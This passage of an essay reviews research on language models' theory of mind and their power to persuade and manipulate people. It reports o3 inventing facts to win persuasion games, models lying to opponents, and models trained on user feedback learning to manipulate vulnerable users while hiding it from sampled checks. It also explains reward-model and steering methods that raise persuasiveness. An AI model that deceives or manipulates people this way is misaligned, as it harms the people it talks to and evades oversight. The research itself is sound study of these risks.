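Mostly the same heads detected outdated information in all three kinds of problem. The correlations between their patterns of effects ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Sahin and colleagues also took the "out of date" signal from one kind of problem and added it to another. In stories about beliefs, the signal from photographs shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from code had 75% of the belief signal's effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief signal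 having only 36% of the code signal's effect.

So these models seem to have learned a general way to check whether a record still matches the world, and they apply it to Alice's belief. They don't seem to have learned a separate skill for understanding her. People may be different, since brain-imaging studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

This makes social data harder to count. If the mechanism is general, a model could learn part of it from programs, maps and old timetables, and might need text about people mainly to learn that beliefs can also go out of date. It could then need much less text about minds than the totals suggest. However, this remains a guess, because Sahin and colleagues didn't investigate when the heads formed or which text produced them. They also used only three story templates, and their method could have missed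 other heads that deal specifically with beliefs.

### What passing the test shows

The most prominent dispute began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 could solve false belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the model couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, still predicted that she would believe the label. This suggests that the model had learned how such stories usually go, rather than why Sam was mistaken in the original.

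Hu and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Asked where Anne will look, a model could answer "the kitchen" just because forks are usually kept there. Companies may also train their models on published examples of the models' failures. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding an entry to a table of multiplication answers after every mistake, which makes the table cover more problems but doesn't give it a way to multiply.

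But a wrong answer can be misleading too. To pass the transparent-bag test, a model has to understand transparency and connect it to what Sam can see, so the test partly measures physical knowledge. James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also do worse on altered stories like these, though models' scores fell further, and nobody takes people's lower scores as evidence that adults have no theory of mind.

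Trott and colleagues described two extreme positions in 2022. One is that if a model passes the tests we use for infants and apes, we should draw the same conclusion about it as we do about them. The other is that a text predictor can't represent beliefs whatever it does, so its success only shows that the test is bad. The second position is awkward because no experiment could count against it.

Whether the ability carries over to new situations matters more for manipulation, and the evidence is against both simple memorisation and a secure understanding. The stories about David and Marta were new, and models can't pass them with the most obvious tricks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 training data and confirmed that the stories weren't in it. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found also works on photographs and code, where remembering the story of Sally and Anne wouldn't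 help. Yet a model can pass with this mechanism and still answer that Marta has forgotten where she put the wine.

The models whose training or inner workings are described above are all small by current standards. Researchers choose them because the leading companies don't publish the training data or inner workings of their best models. The classic tasks are now trivial for the leading companies' models, as Dhole notes, so only harder tests can reveal their limits.

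Results on harder tests vary widely. According to a 2026 paper by Winnie Street and colleagues, GPT-4 performs as well as adults on stories about what one person believes another person thinks, even with several more layers of belief. But Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions correctly and the open model Llama 3.1 70B answered none. In those stories, characters come and go, talk to each other and move objects in many combinations. The experimenters searched for stories that the models would get wrong, so 9% is closer to a worst case than an average.

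GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also more than two years old, so neither score is a good guide to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026. A better test of manipulation might be a game like Decrypto, in which players pass hints to a teammate without letting an opponent work them out. In tests published in 2026, language models played it worse than both people and simple programs that only compare the meanings of words.

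## Whether persuading people requires a model of their minds

Planning theory of mind is the ability to find out what someone thinks and use this to influence them. False belief tests don't show whether a model has it. Moore and colleagues designed a game that tests language models for this ability, then replaced the artificial target with real people to see how much the ability matters for persuading them.

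### A game with a reticent target

In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals by text message. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to pick a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the facts and has its own likes and dislikes.

Suppose the proposals concern school lunches, one of the five topics in the experiments. The persuader cares only about how much choice students have, and so wants Proposal A. The target likes saving money and likes animal welfare, but doesn't care about choice. It doesn't know the four facts marked "unknown":

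| | School budget | Animal welfare | Student choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | No effect | Better (unknown) | More |
| Proposal B | Better (unknown) | Better (unknown) | Less |
| Proposal C | Worse (unknown) | Better | No effect |

The target scores each proposal by adding one point for each effect it likes and subtracting one for each it dislikes. Based on what it knows at the start, the target gives C one point and the others none, so it prefers C.

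The persuader might begin with the best thing about A, which is that it gives students more choice. This has no effect because the target already knows it and doesn't care. If the persuader says that A is better for animals, A ties with C, but the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie. If the persuader then adds that C would cost the school money, C's score drops to zero and the target switches to A. A persuader who goes on to mention everything good about B loses the game, because B then has two points.

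The persuader therefore needs to reveal two facts and withhold two others. To find out which ones, the persuader has to ask what the target likes and what it already knows. In an easier version of the game, the persuader can see both from the start.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help, two spoil the result and five change nothing. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, sometimes repeating one, and either spoiling fact loses the game, the chance of winning is:

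P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never revealing a spoiling fact. The part in brackets is the chance that the remaining draws include both helpful facts. The result is highest for six draws, at 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and only the nine facts could change its choice. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. When the persuader couldn't see the program's information and preferences, o3 won 6% of games, no better than guessing, and people won 29%. When the persuader could see them, o3 won 65% and people won 22%.

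o3 was very good at working out which facts would change the program's choice, but only when it didn't have to find out about the program first. In the hidden games, where it did, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions on average, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game, o3 sent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, without asking whether the program liked either effect. When o3 found out that the program disliked both, it claimed that the proposal's other effect was about three times as large, although effects in this game don't have sizes.

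The human scores are harder to interpret. People did no better when they could see the program's mind, and they still asked 3.4 questions per game when the answers were on the screen. Some people never won and others won every time, so the score may partly measure how many people understood the instructions.

### Why the model didn't ask

An earlier version of the study helps explain what was going wrong. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, on the same game. The model won about 20% of hidden games under the normal instructions and 60% with a transcript of one successful game in its prompt. When it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%, about the same share as when it could see the program's mind.

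These figures are rough because each variant had only 20 games. But a model that improves this much after one example probably doesn't need thousands of conversations to learn the skill. It seems to have already been able to question the target and use the answers, but it didn't recognize that it should without the example. A model trained on Dana's solar-panel transcripts would have the same problem.

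The models without reasoning training asked more questions in the variants, in some cases asking about everything they needed to know in every game, but they won no more often. They apparently couldn't work out how to use the answers.

### Real people as targets

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues paid people to play the target. Each person received a set of likes and dislikes, and a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In the third, people used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows the share of games in which the target chose the proposal the persuader wanted.

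| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 was better than people at persuading human targets in every comparison, but its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown the target's mental state. The most striking figure, 94%, comes from 18 games. In the third experiment, the researchers discarded more than half of the 422 games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences in the survey.

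The model didn't succeed by getting better at finding out what people thought. In the hidden role-play games it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game, far fewer than it had asked the program. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, after reading the same conversations, would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of these games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

Part of the explanation is that people are easier to talk to than the program. They say what they care about without being asked. When two proposals seem equally good, they may go along with the other player, while the program sticks to its first choice. Going along sometimes helped them, because one proposal suited both players. In about a fifth of the role-play games, the target's choice was better for them than the program's would have been, and it was never worse.

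People also respond to arguments that the program would ignore. In a game about school lunches, one target preferred a proposal that gave students more options. o3 replied that extra options would lead to 15–20% food waste and cancel out the savings. Neither claim was among the nine facts, but the target began to change their mind and eventually accepted the proposal o3 wanted. In another game, about ocean energy, o3 described slow-turning turbines, artificial reefs and a 2% royalty for the local town, all of which it had made up.

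Talking more doesn't fully explain the lead either. In the role-play experiment, o3 remained ahead after adjusting for the number of facts revealed and message length, and persuaders who wrote longer messages did worse. However, the fact count covers only the nine official facts, so it leaves out the food waste and would leave out the royalty.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds and that o3 relies on associations between what people say and what tends to persuade them, but they warn that their results don't prove this. o3 may have lost to the program because it is poor at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of who knows what, or because it expects the other player to cooperate. The model that sorted the messages into facts and questions may also have made mistakes.

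The results for human persuaders are another reason for caution. People asked the program 6.1 questions per hidden game but asked other people fewer than two, and the arguments they made to other people would hardly ever have convinced the program. If o3's success with human targets shows that it can persuade without planning theory of mind, most people's success shows the same about them. People can use the skill when nothing else works, but they rarely need it with a cooperative listener.

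### Newer models

The 6% score is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Two studies this year tested newer models on related skills.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in characters by arranging what the characters see. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can put the machine there while she is watching, send her out, and then move it to the lobby. Harder goals involved one character's belief about another's belief, or several beliefs at once. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed just under half of the tasks that involved a false belief, and two older Claude models completed almost none of them.

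This is an easy kind of planning theory of mind. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they see, so the model never has to ask what anyone thinks. That makes the task more like the revealed version of the persuasion game, which o3 was already good at. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital, which is odd if it was using one general method.

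*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which the player watches objects move between containers while characters come and go. The player can then do nothing, or give up half a point to tell someone a fact or ask for one. Next, someone has to say what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer wins a point for that person's team. The right move is to ask only if the player doesn't know the answer, and to tell a teammate only if the teammate is wrong.

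Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models matched a group of ten people at judging what others knew, but failed to detect when their own information was out of date. With written reasoning, the best models got nearly everything right. They also lied well, paying to mislead an opponent who knew the truth and staying silent when the opponent was already wrong.

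In the hidden games, o3 needed to notice its own ignorance. The newer models' success suggests they would do better there, but Ackerman's rules list asking as one of three possible moves, which makes the test similar to the variant in which o1-preview won 80% of its games. Neither study shows whether a newer model would think to ask in an ordinary conversation with a reticent stranger.

### AI against expert persuaders

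If persuading people rarely requires planning theory of mind, a model that is weak at it could still persuade better than skilled humans. The largest comparison so far, a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first three experiments, human persuaders and AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, tried to change people's opinions on ten British policy issues by text.

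One group of human persuaders consisted of roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in these groups won up to £1,000. The table gives effects in percentage points of persuasion.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
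|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. No one in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

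The canvassers' result bears on the view that manipulation takes practice on real people. They worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, with immediate feedback on whether the person agreed to give. Yet they did no better than the tournament winners, who had practised for about three hours. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face about charities, so much of their skill may not carry over to typing about government policy. Still, if practice taught a general ability to read people, we would expect the canvassers to have done better.

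### Supplying information quickly

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies were about 54 words and took a minute and a half. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' speed and length. Models tend not to follow precise length instructions, so the researchers adjusted the requested word count daily until the AI's average matched the debaters'.

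The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. Because people were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is strong evidence that the unrestricted AI's lead depends on speed and length.

Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because a fast writer can fit in more facts. They had an automated system pick out every factual claim in a sample of conversations and check it against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was small enough to be due to chance.

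Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. People who talked to the slowed AI gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their scores for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were lower by only about half as much.

The evidence about claims is weaker than the evidence about speed. Slowing the AI down reduced the number of claims in its messages, but it also made the messages shorter and gave listeners more time to think of objections. No condition in the experiment changed only the number of claims.

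The debaters' figures also don't fit perfectly. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims and wrote about a quarter more words in total, because its conversations lasted longer, yet it did no better. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing ones that suited the listener.

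Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. "Supplying information" in these conversations could include making false claims, so it wasn't necessarily a fair method of persuasion.

Several things could explain why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include a claim that persuades a particular listener. The third explanation matters most for the question of social data.

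Suppose the man has one of eight possible worries about a vaccine, and each worry takes four claims to answer. A persuader who doesn't know which worry he has and can make only 12 claims has a three in eight chance of answering it. With 37 claims, the persuader can answer all eight. A persuader who knows the worry needs only four. Making many claims can therefore replace knowing the listener, as long as the listener keeps reading and no claim weakens the persuader's case. This approach failed in the game with the three proposals because the game was designed so that some facts do weaken the persuader's case.

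### Getting people to give money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about a non-political topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity from 2016 to 2023.

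Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to focus on facts about what a donation achieves, but listeners still rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven methods of persuasion they were asked about, including emotional appeal and encouraging them to plan how they would give. These ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

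It isn't clear that speed explains this result. The donation experiment didn't include a slowed AI, so the AI might have kept some of its lead at human speed. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices and faces, which they normally rely on heavily.

### Whether facts make social data unnecessary

Even an AI that persuades people by knowing a lot and writing quickly needs knowledge about people in general. To argue for a policy, it has to know which facts people will treat as reasons, for example that voters care about hospital waiting times, or that a parent will worry about a side effect that a statistician would ignore. The experiments show that a persuader can do well while knowing little about the particular person it is talking to. But all of the AI systems had learned from huge amounts of writing by and about people, and neither team tested what would happen with less, so the results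 don't show that an AI needs very little social data to persuade people.

The comparison with experts also tests persuasion through information more thoroughly than other approaches. In the opinion experiments, every AI had instructions to persuade by providing information, because the same team's 2025 experiments had found that this worked best. The human persuaders could choose their own methods. In 71% of conversations they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This is some evidence that understanding the listener doesn't help much in a short chat, but the persuaders may have turned to stories and listening when facts weren't working.

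Reading people might matter more when they are unwilling to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with people who initially disagreed with the persuader. Among those who opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially agreed less.

But these opponents had volunteered for a paid study and were willing to read what their partner wrote. Someone who suspects a trick may leave, lie about their reasons or refuse to answer. The closest either study came to such a person was the program in Moore and colleagues' first experiment, and even it answered every question honestly. Moore and colleagues expect that humans might be better than o3 at persuading people who think carefully about each argument, but they leave this for future work.

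All the persuaders were strangers who talked to someone for about 15 minutes, so the experiment did not test long relationships. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months. Lasting influence may therefore require repeated contact, and a friend or doctor who knows someone well may have an advantage that the strangers in the experiment lacked. An AI that remembers its users could gain some of that advantage.

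How speech affects persuasion is also largely an open question. People may find it easier to build trust or notice hesitation when they can hear or see each other, but a spoken conversation limits how many facts anyone can fit in. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest the difference between speech and text may be modest. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. The other found that skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Both are about human persuasion, so they don't show how an AI with a voice would compare with a canvasser at the door.

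Exploitation probably depends most on understanding the individual. A fraudster who wants a widower's savings has to find out that he is lonely, that his daughter handles his bank account and that he is ashamed to ask her for help. A list of facts about investment returns might only make him call his daughter. Neither set of experiments resembles this, because nobody stood to lose more than a small bonus and the persuaders had no reason to look for a weakness. Other trials of covert and commercial persuasion come closer, but a chatbot needs much less information about a customer to sell a product than the fraudster needs about the widower.

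## How much human feedback makes an AI more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on real listeners' reactions and measured how much more persuasive the models became. The results bear on whether an AI needs practice to become good at manipulation. They also bear on whether practice on real people costs too much, as people who think an AI needs it usually claim.

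### Copying successes and predicting reactions

The training data came from an early round of conversations in which models of various sizes tried to change British adults' opinions on political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained models to imitate the most successful conversations. To find these, they left out the weakest persuaders and predicted each listener's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, politics and other factors. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. They then trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to imitate the AI's messages in about 9,000 of these conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

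Luck is a likely reason imitation did so little. Suppose the AI's messages explain only 5% of the variation in how much listeners' opinions change, and the rest comes from the listeners. The top quarter of conversations will be about 1.27 standard deviations above average in opinion change, but the messages in them will be only √0.05 × 1.27 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations better than average. A model trained to imitate them is mostly copying ordinary messages that happened to reach receptive people. Its training data also includes no failed conversations to compare them with.

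The researchers had more success with a reward model, a second model that scores the persuader's possible replies. They trained GPT-4o to do this on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained the model to predict, using only the part before the cut, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how the listener would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it harder for the model to succeed by memorising quirks of the data.

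In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The leading companies' own models gained much less. The reward model added 0.63 points to their average effect of 9.8. It made no difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, where it chose from 20 replies instead of 12.

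Choosing among replies can help only if the replies differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the average gain from choosing one of 12 is:

gain = 1.63 × σ × r

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the real effects. With 20 replies, 1.63 rises only to 1.87, so most of the difference between the two experiments is probably chance. A model that writes 12 nearly identical replies has a small σ and gains little even from a perfect reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the companies' models improved less.

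They also think their method underestimates what a reward model could do. All 12 replies followed the same instructions about how to persuade, so the reward model could never select, say, a story over a list of statistics.

### Feedback compared with other improvements

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive. "Computation" in this table means the total used in pretraining, which grows with model size and the amount of text.

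| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |

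Among open models with identical chat training, ten times as much computation added 1.83 points. The reward model added 2.32 points to the open models, a gain that at the same rate would take about 19 times as much computation (10^(2.32/1.83)). A fairly small number of reactions from real people therefore helped as much as training on far more text, as the practice view predicts.

However, the companies' models already had about 94% of their final persuasive effect before anyone added the reward model, so a model doesn't need this kind of training to change people's opinions in a nine-minute conversation about politics. A few sentences of instructions to use facts also helped about as much as the reward model helped the open models.

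Human feedback may not have produced the whole gain. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which was already a better persuader than Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o might have picked better replies than Llama's average without being trained on any of the 56,283 conversations. This would also explain why GPT-4o itself and stronger models gained so little. The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4o chose the replies without this training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

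Extra factual claims explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model's choices contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, and across the different instructions each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The rest of the gain may come from choosing claims that suited the listener better, or from tone and wording. The 0.35 figure is rough because a claim's effect may depend on why the model made it.

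Feedback from listeners didn't favour true claims. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. Most listeners can't check a statistic during a conversation, so their reactions contain little information about whether it was true.

Giving the models personal data about the listener never added more than one point, which is less than many people feared. The models received the listener's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. People often volunteer their reasons in conversation anyway, so the result may understate how much it helps to know someone. Still, it suggests that a company with a large file on each user has only a small advantage in a single political conversation.

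The largest improvement in the table, 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o, is the least informative because OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it changed the model's post-training. The improvement could come from human feedback, from the newer version making more claims, or from something else.

### What the conversations cost

The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. If all 56,283 took that long, and each listener earned $20 an hour, the rate in Barnes's calculation, the cost is roughly:

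56,283 × 9 minutes ≈ 8,400 hours

8,400 hours × $20 ≈ $170,000

Listeners also answered questions before and after each conversation. If each session took 20 minutes in total, the sessions would add up to about 19,000 hours and cost $375,000. These are estimates, and the cost could be half as much if the pay was closer to $10 an hour. The 56,283 conversations also seem to include control conversations on topics such as cats and office work, since the study's supplement lists only 47,799 in which an AI tried to persuade someone.

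Even the higher estimate is small for a company that trains large models, and it is a modest amount of practice by human standards. The number of conversations is close to the low estimate of how many times a child has tried to influence someone by age six, and 8,400 hours is less than two years of a child's waking life.

What makes practice expensive is that each conversation reveals so little. Suppose listeners' opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a developer wants to know whether one argument works better than another by a single point. With 3,200 conversations for each argument, the standard error of the comparison is:

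√(20²/3,200 + 20²/3,200) = 0.5 points

With 6,400 conversations, the one-point difference is only twice the standard error, about the least that most researchers would accept as evidence. At $3 to $7 per conversation, answering this one small question costs about $19,000 to $45,000.

This may partly explain why professional canvassers weren't better persuaders. A canvasser who has had 10,000 conversations could settle one or two such questions in a career, even with perfect records. A reward model gets more out of the same data because it learns about many arguments at once and pools what thousands of listeners said. The 47,799 persuasive conversations contain about 325,000 messages from listeners, far more than a canvasser could remember.

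Cost therefore doesn't rule out having a model practice persuasion, even on a much larger scale. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one amount of training data, so their results don't show how much further a model would improve with ten or a hundred times as much.

The researchers also collected the data only once, whereas a child tries something, sees it fail and tries something else the same afternoon. They never used the reward model to update the persuader's parameters. A system that repeatedly practised on people and learned from each batch of conversations might improve much more, or it might soon reach the limit of how much a nine-minute conversation can change a stranger's mind.

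### Learning to steer people in simple games

In an earlier experiment, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI on a simulation of people instead. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they considered it "unfeasible" to train a system directly on people, because people respond slowly and the system needs so many attempts. They first trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices in a game. They then trained a second network to steer the first towards choices the researchers had picked in advance, and finally tested the second network on real people.

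In one game, the player chooses between two squares 100 times and sometimes gets a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the steering network decides whether each square hides a reward. Its goal is to get the player to choose a particular square as often as possible, but it has to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it can't put more behind that one.

The imitation learned from about 48,000 choices made by 484 people. When the steering network played against 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time. One might expect 50%, since both squares held the same number of rewards.

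The network did this by hiding the other square's rewards. It began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the player was choosing that square regularly, it placed rewards behind the other one, where the player was unlikely to find them. Some players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square. The network left that try unrewarded, then put a reward behind the other square on the next turn, when the player had gone back to the target. It misled players by showing them an unrepresentative sample of real outcomes, much as a person who palters misleads with true statements.

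Another game is closer to a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can send some to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to send back. The model imitating the player was trained on just 2,320 decisions, made by 232 people whose partner had repaid them at random. Each person was paid 40 cents plus a cent per unit earned, so the data probably cost less than $1,000.

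Dezfouli and colleagues trained one steering network to play the partner and earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner had. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another network, trained to equalize both sides' earnings, produced a smaller gap between them in games with 155 people. The same small set of human data could therefore be used for either goal.

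The effect was smaller in a test of attention, in which people press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The imitation was trained on data from 770 people. A steering network then set the order of the shapes before the test, so it could not adapt to the participants' responses. The 139 people who got its order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

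These networks weren't trained on any text, so they started with no information about trust, boredom or greed. The results are therefore good evidence that, in a simple enough situation, a machine can learn to manipulate people by observing a few thousand to a few hundred thousand choices. Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked.

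The implications for conversation are more limited because a persuader can say almost anything, while a player in the first game has two options and the partner in the trust game has five. An imitation of a listener has to cover far more situations than 2,320 decisions could. The reward model in the 2025 experiments can be seen as such an imitation, and it needed tens of thousands of conversations and everything GPT-4o had already learned from text.

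An imitation is also reliable only in situations like those it learned from. In the two-square game, the steering network got the imitation to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but got people to choose it only 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the people tested differed from those the imitation learned from. They also warn that a steering network can push an imitation into situations that never came up in the human data, where the imitation will predict behavior poorly. Training a system harder against an imitation makes it more likely to find tricks that don't work on people.

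### Simulated listeners

Language models have already learned a lot about how people talk, so a developer might use one as the listener without any human data. Cheng and You (2025) tried this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. Their approach uses Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how much a persuader can gain by choosing what to reveal, even when the listener knows what the persuader is doing.

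For example, suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 cars are sound, and customers buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the dealer says nothing, nobody buys. If he tells the truth about every car, he sells 30. But if he recommends the 30 sound cars and 30 of the bad ones, a recommended car is exactly 50% likely to be sound, and he sells 60. The customers can know he does this and still find his recommendations worth following.

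Cheng and You built about 2,700 training cases from claims in four collections of human arguments, including online debates and a forum where people ask others to change their minds. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to argue for the claims, and rewarded it when a larger Llama model moved towards agreement on a seven-point scale.

After training, the small model moved this listener by 0.38 points over three rounds, up from 0.21. Some of the improvement carried over to listeners it hadn't trained with. Its effect on a Mistral model rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, and its effect on a Qwen model rose from 0.80 to 0.87. But DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model with no such training, moved the original listener by 1.27 points, more than three times as far as the small model did after training.

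The existing records of human persuasion supplied only the topics, and all the reactions that the model learned from came from an AI. The records would be a cheap source of human reactions, especially where people say that an argument changed their mind. But like Dana's sales transcripts, they don't show what would have happened with a different argument.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of listener. Before any training, the small model had more than six times as much effect on the Mistral model as on the Llama one, a far larger difference than training made with either. Real people may respond differently from both. Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations and judged the AI listener's responses, and Cheng and You concluded from these judgements that the listener's changes of opinion were generally reasonable. This is weaker evidence than a test of the trained model on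 people, which Cheng and You didn't run.

Other evidence on whether AI can stand in for human listeners is mixed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reviewed research that found models' ratings of arguments agreed fairly well with people's. A 2024 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues, which Cheng and You cite, did not find this.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network to steer Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, and then tested it on their imitation of people. The imitation chose the target square only 58.1% of the time. That advantage over an even split was less than a third of what a network trained on the imitation itself achieved. A language model resembles a person far more than Q-learning does, so an AI trained to persuade one should lose less of its advantage in conversation with people, but nobody can tell how much less without testing it on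 them.

Simulated listeners are therefore useful for making limited human data go further, but relying on them alone is risky. A developer could train a model mostly on simulated conversations, then use a few thousand real ones to test which of the tactics it learned work on people.

### Learning from users' approval

People talk to a popular chatbot without being paid. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them rated one reply, the company would collect 50,000 ratings in a week, nearly as many as the number of conversations used to train the reward model.

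Training on such ratings could even make a model less persuasive, because agreeing with people is one of the easiest ways to be liked. But a model that learns what each kind of user likes to hear is still learning from interactive data, and it can learn to manipulate those users.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, to get good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to say whatever earned approval. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

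When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to such tactics, a model learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of its conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong. Further safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes just made the manipulation subtler.

Language models played all of these users, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that training for approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but it didn't measure how many real people would reward manipulation or how many conversations a model would need to find them.

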